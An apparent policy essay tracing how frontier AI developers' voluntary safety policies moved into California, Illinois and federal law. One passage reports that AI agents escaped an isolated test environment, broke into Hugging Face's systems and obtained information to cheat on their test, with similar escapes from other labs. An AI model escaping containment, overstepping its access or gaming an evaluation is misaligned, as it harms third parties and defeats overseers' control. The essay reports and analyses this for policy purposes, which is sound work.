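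Voluntary commitments may still have legal consequences under SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading safety statements is not limited to the framework it requires companies to publish. A developer may drop a voluntary promise, but it could be breaking the law if it tells the public that it still keeps the promise. The Attorney General might also argue that a policy like the RSP meets the statute's definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it. No court has considered either point.

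### What a company can still abandon quietly

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said SB 53 ensured that such commitments could not be "abandoned quietly later" when companies' models improved or competition grew fiercer. Anthropic was referring to transparency practices, so the end of its pause promise does not contradict the statement. But a reader could easily have taken the statement more broadly, and Anthropic cited very similar conditions when it rewrote the RSP ten weeks later.

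A large frontier developer would break California law if it stopped publishing a safety framework, reporting on new frontier models at release or running an anonymous reporting channel, even if it did so openly.

A company can abandon commitments in its legally required framework, such as its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, but it must publish the change within 30 days.

A company could cut back what it publishes beyond the legal minimum without announcing it. System cards from the leading developers contain far more than the summaries that SB 53 requires, and could be reduced to short summaries. The same is true of Risk Reports. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the discussion of misaligned AI systems alone runs to more than 60 pages, including a section on the assessment's limitations. SB 53 requires a summary of the risks from internal use, which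 the state keeps confidential. Williams and Freund think the information in Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect companies to give regulators, so officials might still learn much of it if Anthropic stopped publishing, but the public would not.

The laws also don't cover promises about conduct in a voluntary policy. Anthropic disclosed the change when it dropped its commitment to pause, because its own rules require it to publish changes and many people were watching. A less closely watched company could delete such a promise without announcing it.

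### Whether the lost promises belonged in law

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic's rewrite, and there is no good evidence that it helped cause it. Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason, and it complained that there was too little government action. One reading of these events is still that the law now requires a minimum of disclosure while companies have dropped the promises that would have stopped a dangerous model. The dates fit that reading, and a company that can point to its compliance with a statute may find it easier to give up something stricter.

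The other reading is that promises no company could keep alone were never suitable as legal requirements. This argument is strongest for security against the most capable states (SL5). If SL5 is impossible at present, a law requiring it would ban frontier models, and legislators who wanted a ban would do better to say so. The argument is less clear-cut for fixed thresholds. A statute that depended on a test nobody can interpret would cause constant litigation, but a law can require measurable tiers and let each company set the numbers, subject to a regulator's objection, as the Code does.

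Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause, that a careful developer would fall behind careless ones, is an argument for requiring a pause by law. A law that binds all developers removes that problem, at least among the companies it can reach. Anthropic itself writes in version 3.0 that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Amodei now wants a law that would block models past certain thresholds unless safety has kept up. The serious objection is that American law would not bind a Chinese developer. The EU has accepted a version of the rule despite a similar problem, although each signatory still writes its own test of acceptable risk. A company might try to write a test that excuses its risk because its rivals' models are just as dangerous. That reasoning,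 which version 3.0 allows if the board and the trustees approve, would fit poorly with the Code.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it. They see three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic said would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep.

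They still see real losses. A pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and they doubt that a report in which a company admits high risk but defends a release would cause the same alarm. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades itself and decides what to redact. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models, neither of which depends on what its rivals do. If the problem is one of collective action, they write, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

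They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like Risk Reports. The state laws offer little protection against this. A developer that removed a commitment to pause from the framework the law requires would have to publish a justification, but it could copy Anthropic's.

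## Extending the law to audits, unreleased models and the whole United States

Anthropic's Risk Reports are voluntary today, as system cards were before SB 53. If the pattern repeats, other developers will copy practices like these and a later law will require them. In 2026 lawmakers and companies tried to extend the first laws to cover outside audits, unreleased models and the whole United States. Existing company practice explains only part of what they proposed.

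### An annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. Illinois adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue test. It also requires much the same framework, transparency reports and incident reports, and uses New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California had already written the companies' practices into law, so Illinois could draft its act from existing statutes without consulting company policies.

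Each year a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York law. The developer publishes a redacted summary and sends the full report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the National Law Review. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's ban on false statements takes effect in January 2027, and the requirements for the framework, reports and audit take effect in January 2028.

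An auditor could have helped to settle the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had only published documents to work from, but an auditor could have checked internal records and asked staff how they had understood OpenAI's promise before the release. If a developer uses one framework for all three states, an Illinois audit that found a breach would also give California evidence that the developer had violated SB 53.

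But the Illinois auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises, not whether its framework is good enough. A company with a vague framework should pass easily, while a detailed framework gives the auditor more to find. The audit makes breaches easier to detect, as intended, so it also adds to the incentive to promise little. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a move from self-reporting to independent verification, which is accurate as long as "verification" means verifying conduct.

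Anthropic's RSP already provided for a similar outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company has followed its own procedures. OpenAI promised in 2023 to have its evaluations audited, but that concerns the quality of the tests rather than compliance with procedures. There is no sign that other developers had adopted Anthropic's kind of review before Illinois acted. The Illinois audit resembles Anthropic's practice, but it more likely came from earlier bills. SB 1047 included an annual audit in 2024, the first print of New York's RAISE Act included one in 2025, and SB 53 had one until its last weeks in the legislature.

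CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315 before it passed, and that OpenAI cited its wish for a national standard limited to the most capable models and the worst harms. Both houses had approved the bill by the end of May. Anthropic says it was the first AI company to back it, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill that would have let developers escape liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never backed the liability shield.

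This is a real change for Anthropic, which had criticised the mandatory audit in SB 1047. It required fairly little of Anthropic, though, because the company was already paying for a similar review and its competitors apparently were not. OpenAI's support is harder to interpret, because opposing the bill would probably have achieved nothing. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

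### Auditors without an audit in California

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires frontier developers to undergo audits. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets rules for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems. McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. In an early version of AB 1405, analysed by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), the audit standards applied to audits carried out under some other state statute, and SB 53 does not require any audits.

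An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, was more ambitious than the final law. A new state commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply. The minimum set would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced set would have identified systems that went substantially further and reflected "emerging best practices". As the leading developers improved, the commission could have raised the advanced standard, and customers could have asked other companies to meet it. The final law instead places the voluntary scheme under the Government Operations Agency.

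McNerney credits the idea to Newsom's expert group, saying that the law "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of its report. The borrowing is therefore documented, but it came from academics and policy researchers rather than AI developers. The group wanted outside assessment, but commenters told it that evaluators lacked common standards, and the two laws address that objection first. Illinois instead required the audit first and gave the auditing profession 18 months to develop.

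Even supporters of audits are still working on the difficulties. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who is considering mandatory audits, asked how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure (both reported in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is easier to define for Illinois than for California, because an auditor in Illinois can measure a company against its own framework.

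Wiener predicted in February 2026 that an audit requirement could return under California's next governor, who takes office in January 2027 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

### Models that nobody has released

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. They escaped an environment that should have been cut off from the internet and obtained information that would have helped them cheat on the test. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that one of the models involved was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack. Days later Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

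SB 53 had not required any of this. Constantin, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is mostly because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once it has happened and exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

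The closest fit is the clause on models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, and it has a reason to conclude that the risk is not materially higher.

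SB 53's other disclosure duties did not help the public either. Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a prototype that stays in the laboratory, and their summaries of risk from internal use are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services might eventually have read about the incident in one of those summaries, but only if OpenAI had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two requests from the company's LinkedIn post. The first would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second called for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so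 that models could not bypass the developer's internal controls.

The requests are limited in two ways. First, the definition of a serious incident closely describes the July attack, but it would miss a model that copied itself elsewhere in the company's own systems without touching anybody else's. Second, the proposal is about monitoring and security, while the incident exposed a gap in reporting. A developer could detect an attack through monitoring and still have no duty to tell California, unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. In November, Ziosi and co-authors listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

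An incident prompted this proposal, which was not based on any leading developer's established practice. But OpenAI had recently changed its own practices. On 18 August it announced that it had tightened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some training, and three days later it asked the state to require monitoring by all developers. Usually one company adopts a practice and others copy it before legislators act, but this time the others had no time to copy it.

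Several reports called the request a reversal by a company that had fought SB 53. Diario TI more cautiously calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom never named the bill. OpenAI had openly opposed a different bill, SB 1047. But the letter had asked California to accept other governments' rules in place of its own, and a year later OpenAI was asking the state to go further than anyone else in the country.

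No amendment along these lines is known to have followed. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request, which left almost no chance of passing one in 2026. The request therefore had little short-term downside for OpenAI. Whether the company presses for the amendment when a new legislature sits in 2027 will be better evidence of how much it wants the change.

### What the companies want from Congress

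In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a national transparency standard similar to SB 53. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, and would make it illegal for them to lie about following the framework. Anthropic's second proposal, published in June 2026, goes further. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

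Some of the June proposal would turn company practice into law. Developers would have to publish regular risk reports, which Anthropic had started doing only that February, and an independent evaluator would have to publish a review of them. In asking for this review, Anthropic went beyond its own policy, which requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in certain cases.

Four months before it proposed that Congress create a power to block releases, Anthropic had removed the pause from its own policy, arguing that one careful company could not hold back alone. Asking for a rule that would stop every company is consistent with that argument. The proposal is also better evidence of conviction than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. Anthropic wrote that the authority it wanted went beyond any existing proposal in Congress, so it was not trying to head off something stricter. This evidence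 is limited, though, because Anthropic gives up nothing by making the proposal until Congress acts on it.

OpenAI took longer to reach a similar position. During 2026 it began to describe state laws as the foundation for a national one. Under this approach, which it calls reverse federalism, states adopt compatible rules and Congress later builds on them. In its August post it called SB 53 an "important foundation". On 9 September, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national safety rules. By then a demanding bill was already before the House, so OpenAI's call is weaker evidence of its motives than Anthropic's call is of Anthropic's motives.

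### How Washington has tried to displace state law

Congress can pass laws that displace state law, which is called federal preemption, but a president cannot do this alone. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, therefore works indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. It also directed the Commerce Department to list those laws within 90 days. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the list and other parts of the plan had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

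Congress had already declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, which would have attached preemption to unrelated legislation, also failed, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* recounts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again, with a blueprint saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

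SB 53 does that, so a statute that followed the blueprint without adding federal duties would remove the legal baseline. Signatories of the EU Code would still have obligations in Europe, but Meta, which did not sign, would no longer be subject to the clearest rule requiring it to keep a safety framework. The blueprint would spare general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud, so California could probably still have brought its suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law.

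No court has yet decided whether federal policy displaces a state AI law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, which covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, not frontier models. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices to the public, before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power.

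Pressure has worked without a ruling elsewhere too. Fiefia, a Republican, introduced a Utah bill much like SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, a published safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). New York and Illinois went ahead regardless. White House pressure seems to have deterred a Republican state where it has influence, but had little visible effect on Democratic-run states, where most of this legislation was coming from anyway.

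### Two federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from legislating on how companies build AI, after which both the freeze and the federal duties would have expired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze.

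IAPP's *A View from DC* says the draft built on the Illinois audit. The draft did expand the idea, but it came out on 4 June, within a week of the Illinois legislature finishing its work, so the two more likely shared a source.

On 23 July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose wording draws on California legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, the same words as in SB 53. It defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", a phrase that goes back to SB 1047. Less than three years after the first RSP, a practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began voluntarily had passed through state law into a bill in Congress.

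| | SB 53 | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Size test | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years for the heavier duties |
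| Outside checks | Developer says whether it used any | Independent evaluator publishes a review | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers by a licensed verifier |
| Power to stop a model | None | Government can block or deter release | Temporary emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Tied to global revenue, rising with repeated violations | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

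According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. No state has done this. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

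The bill sets an unusually permissive standard, under which safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anthropic applies a similar test in its Risk Reports, which explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The bill's test might allow a very useful model to carry a large risk, and the benefits are easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster.

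The FRONTIER Act would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. It copies SB 53's list of critical safety incidents but drops the injury requirement, so losing control of a model would count even if no one was hurt. The printed text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so this wording probably predates the disclosure.

### How a national law could raise or lower the baseline

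SB 53 already covers large developers wherever they are based, so a national law would not extend the duties to many more places. Crowell & Moring argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created "essentially a national framework". The FRONTIER Act would expand the duties and add enforcers, since state attorneys general could choose to enforce it alongside the federal attorney general. It would also change who is covered.

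SB 53 does not require a developer with $300 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a framework, but the federal bill would. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending must publish one under SB 53, but would no longer have to if the federal bill displaced that law. The first kind of company is probably more common among frontier developers, which usually spend more than they earn, so on balance the federal test seems better targeted.

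However, coverage could shrink later because the Under Secretary may raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, the federal government would need a new statute to cover them, and the states could not cover them either while preemption lasted. Developers would also have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, so if preemption took effect at once, the state duties could end before the federal ones began.

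Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on what developers disclose about risk, who audits them and how they report incidents. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside these areas and would probably stand.

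The industry wants one national rule, arguing that dozens of different state laws are costly to follow. The CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the three frontier laws use almost the same text and a company that writes a framework for one has done most of the work for all three.

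The main harm of a federal ceiling would be to prevent future state laws. Between 2024 and 2026, states made nearly every addition to the baseline, including Illinois's audit and New York's dedicated office, while Congress passed nothing. A federal statute that fixed developers' duties and barred states from adding to them would have to be much better than existing law to make up for that. Anthropic sensibly opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its June proposal, and the FRONTIER Act falls short of that proposal on computing threshold and penalties.

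After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on the 19th. It included "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not published the full text.

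A federal floor would set a national minimum while letting states continue to codify safety practices. It would also produce lawsuits over which law is more protective. A state might, for example, require faster incident reports than the federal law but define incidents more narrowly, as New York does, and the outline leaves open who would decide such a case.

The state laws and the executive order remain in place for now. The current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to introduce her bill again, and Trump could veto it. Neither Fiefia nor EPIC's representative on the December panel expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Wiener won a seat in the House in November. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), he wants federal safety standards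 with independent verification, a requirement that California's legislature cut from his bill.

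## Is law the main way a leader's practices bind its rivals?

A safety practice can spread from a leading developer to its rivals without binding any of them. OpenAI chose to borrow ideas from Anthropic's policy in 2023, and it could have dropped them a month later. Three tests help to show whether something binds a rival:

- *Reach.* Does the rule apply to a rival that doesn't want it?
- *Effect.* Does the rival behave differently from how it would have behaved anyway?
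- *Staying power.* Does the obligation last if the rival changes its mind, or if the leader it copied does?

A statute that requires every developer to do what it already does applies widely and lasts, but it has no immediate effect. A public pledge might change a company's conduct within weeks, then be forgotten within a year.

### What the early advocates expected

In its February 2026 review of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic listed four ways it had hoped the policy would work. First, making safeguards a condition of launching a model would push staff to finish them quickly. Second, the policy would start a race to the top, and policies like it would become industry standards or inform laws. Third, when a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Fourth, governments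 would be ready to coordinate by the time models reached the highest thresholds, where one company could not do enough alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, gave regulation a bigger role. He wanted companies to try out safety practices that regulators could then require. Those practices would set a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. He says that his argument always depended on government action and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. His writing from 2023 supports him on regulation, because he argued there that a broad consensus on pausing under certain conditions would make it easier to get "well-designed, well-enforced regulation".

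Others made similar arguments at the time. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary action by companies isn't enough, but that responsible scaling policies make effective regulation easier, partly by giving governments information about existing practice. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that governments were good at handling an industry in which 80% of the companies had committed to safety standards and the other 20% were "charging ahead recklessly", because the solution was obvious. He had seen more progress from approaching companies first, but saw no reason not to approach governments as well.

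Some outsiders got a different impression from Anthropic's staff. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding, like being tied to a mast. Habryka says that Karnofsky always described it as a weaker kind of commitment. Both accounts could be true, because the people who wrote the policy may have been aiming at regulation while their colleagues defended it as a promise. But the difference matters for how well a voluntary policy lasts, because a rival that copied Anthropic's promise to pause was copying a promise that the policy's main later editor never thought should bind the company on its own.

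### Pledges that companies make together

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 covered only the sixteen companies that chose to sign, but they seem to have had an effect. Ten of the twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list were signatories. Three of those ten had frameworks before the summit. The other seven, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, wrote theirs after promising to and before any American frontier law was in force. The commitments may not be the only cause, because the EU AI Act had passed and some of these companies were probably preparing for it. Magic and Nvidia also wrote frameworks without signing at Seoul.

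The commitments bind their signatories only weakly. Six of the sixteen still had not published a framework for frontier models ten months after the deadline, and the text included no way to penalise them.

The White House used the same method on 29 September 2026. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

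1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Its signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, and xAI, which signed only the Code's safety chapter. But Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the Code, did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer.

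The outside audit is the part of the accord most likely to change what companies do. California's legislature removed an audit requirement from SB 53, and Illinois's doesn't apply until January 2028. If Meta and xAI hire auditors in 2027, the accord will have led to audits that no American statute yet requires. However, the auditor only has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The four layers also report their findings to the board, not the public, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

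The signatories wrote that they would take these steps whether or not anyone required them to. They also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text. So even the companies that preferred a pledge expected that law might follow.

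A public pledge can have some legal force. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out that a company that advertises a product on the strength of its safety practices could be sued for deceptive advertising. If its shares trade publicly, as those of Google, Meta and Nvidia do, it may also be liable for misleading its shareholders. SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements could also apply, for example if a signatory falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. But these rules apply only to false claims, so a company can stop a practice if it also stops claiming to follow it.

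Under version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic also pledges to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund think this supports a race to the top and urge other companies to copy it. The pledge is the closest any developer has come to writing the race to the top into its own rules. But Anthropic itself judges the evidence and the cost, and the pledge does nothing to make rivals follow Anthropic.

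### Contracts and courts

Governments can also impose practices as customers. An agency could refuse to buy models from developers without a safety framework, though the rule would reach only developers that wanted the sale. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set purchasing conditions on a different subject, telling agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Nobody has documented a contract that made a developer adopt a rival's catastrophic-risk practices.

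A government customer may also want fewer restrictions than the developer does. Early in 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Department of War over limits on how the military could use its models. Contracts are therefore an unreliable way to spread a leader's safeguards, since a new administration or procurement officer can change the terms.

Private customers could have a similar influence. Brookings suggests that risk assessments and transparency reports may become expected in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, leading startups that SB 53 doesn't cover to adopt them voluntarily. A leader's practices would then extend to those companies too, although the law would have helped to create the expectation.

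Courts could reach even a developer that signed nothing and sold nothing to the government. In a negligence case, an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry custom counts as evidence. A company that departs from the custom has to explain why, while following it provides a partial defence.

The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey while under tow. The tugs had no working radio sets, so their masters missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one towing line regularly equipped its tugs with radios, so the defendants could argue that they had followed the custom of the trade. The court found them liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that radios were cheap and reliable, and that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device.

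A similar argument could one day apply to AI. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and it has shown that a company can run them and stay competitive. If a rival released an equally capable model without them and the model helped somebody make a weapon, the victims could argue that the rival had left out an available and affordable safeguard. Anthropic's practice would then count against the rival, much as SB 1047 would have allowed.

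Lawsuits are an unreliable way to bind rivals to a leader's practices, because courts act only after somebody has been hurt, victims must prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, and the developer may be unable to pay. The argument that a rival should have matched the leader's practice is also weaker for expensive safeguards. Anthropic has said that it can't commit on its own to security against state-level attackers, and a rival would quote that statement in its defence. No court is known to have used a frontier safety framework as evidence of industry custom.

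| Route | Reach | Effect so far | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Large frontier developers, willing or not | New reports and legal documents, with little known change in safeguards | High for the duty to have a framework, low for its contents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Any provider of the most capable models on the EU market | Signatories must justify releases to a regulator | High for the Act's duties |
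| Seoul commitments | Sixteen signatories | Seven signatories wrote their first framework afterwards | Low |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Too early to tell | Low |
| Government contracts | Developers that want the sale | None documented for catastrophic risk | Lasts as long as the buyer's policy |
| Courts and industry custom | Any developer that a court can reach | None documented | Moderate, because custom can weaken |

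### The case for codification

Unlike the pledges, state and European laws apply to companies that would rather not comply, and a company can't withdraw from them by itself. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model in November 2026, but nothing obliges OpenAI or xAI to wait. A statute requiring the delay would have applied to all three companies.

Anthropic's policy shows that a voluntary rule is much easier to change than a law, though the third version still took a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the procedure from the October 2024 version, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it in consultation with the trustees. All of these people work for the company or oversee it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April,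 five weeks after version 3.0, and three more revisions followed by July. California's legislature is not known to have amended SB 53 in that time.

Laws are harder to weaken than company policies, though they aren't permanent either. A rival can weaken its own policy by persuading its board, but to weaken a statute it has to persuade a legislature, usually in public and against opposition. Still, the stricter version of New York's RAISE Act seems to have been in force for about a week before the legislature replaced it, and Congress may yet preempt the state laws.

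In its review, Anthropic counts SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code among the RSP's successes. It says that the principles behind the voluntary standards "helped to inform" early AI policy, and that encouraging transparency frameworks was what the RSP had set out to do. Anthropic is assessing its own work, but the claim is modest, and California's legislature confirmed part of it by stating in SB 53 that developers had already established such frameworks as best practice. Anthropic got laws about publishing frameworks, but not the government action it had hoped for when models reached the higher thresholds, and it noted that policy had shifted towards competitiveness.

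Karnofsky says law follows company practice so closely partly because policymakers, in his experience, care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible and whether it would slow the industry down. A practice that developers already carry out eases both concerns, so it is much easier to require. The leading developer can therefore influence the law through its own practice, which serves as evidence that a requirement is reasonable. But legislators who want proof of feasibility will seldom require anything that no company has tried.

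Hubinger had also predicted that early, imperfect rules would lead to better ones, arguing in a forum comment that putting RSPs into policy "makes it easier not harder" to get stronger regulation later. The evidence since then is mixed. Illinois built on the text of California's SB 53 and added an audit, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress copied SB 53's wording while adding emergency powers and minimum standards for frameworks. In New York, however, SB 53 gave the governor a milder text to replace a stricter bill that had not been based on it.

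### The case against

Most of the developers that SB 53 covers had safety frameworks before it took effect. Brookings concludes that the law levels the playing field more than it creates new duties. If the companies would have kept their frameworks anyway, the law has little effect, however widely it applies.

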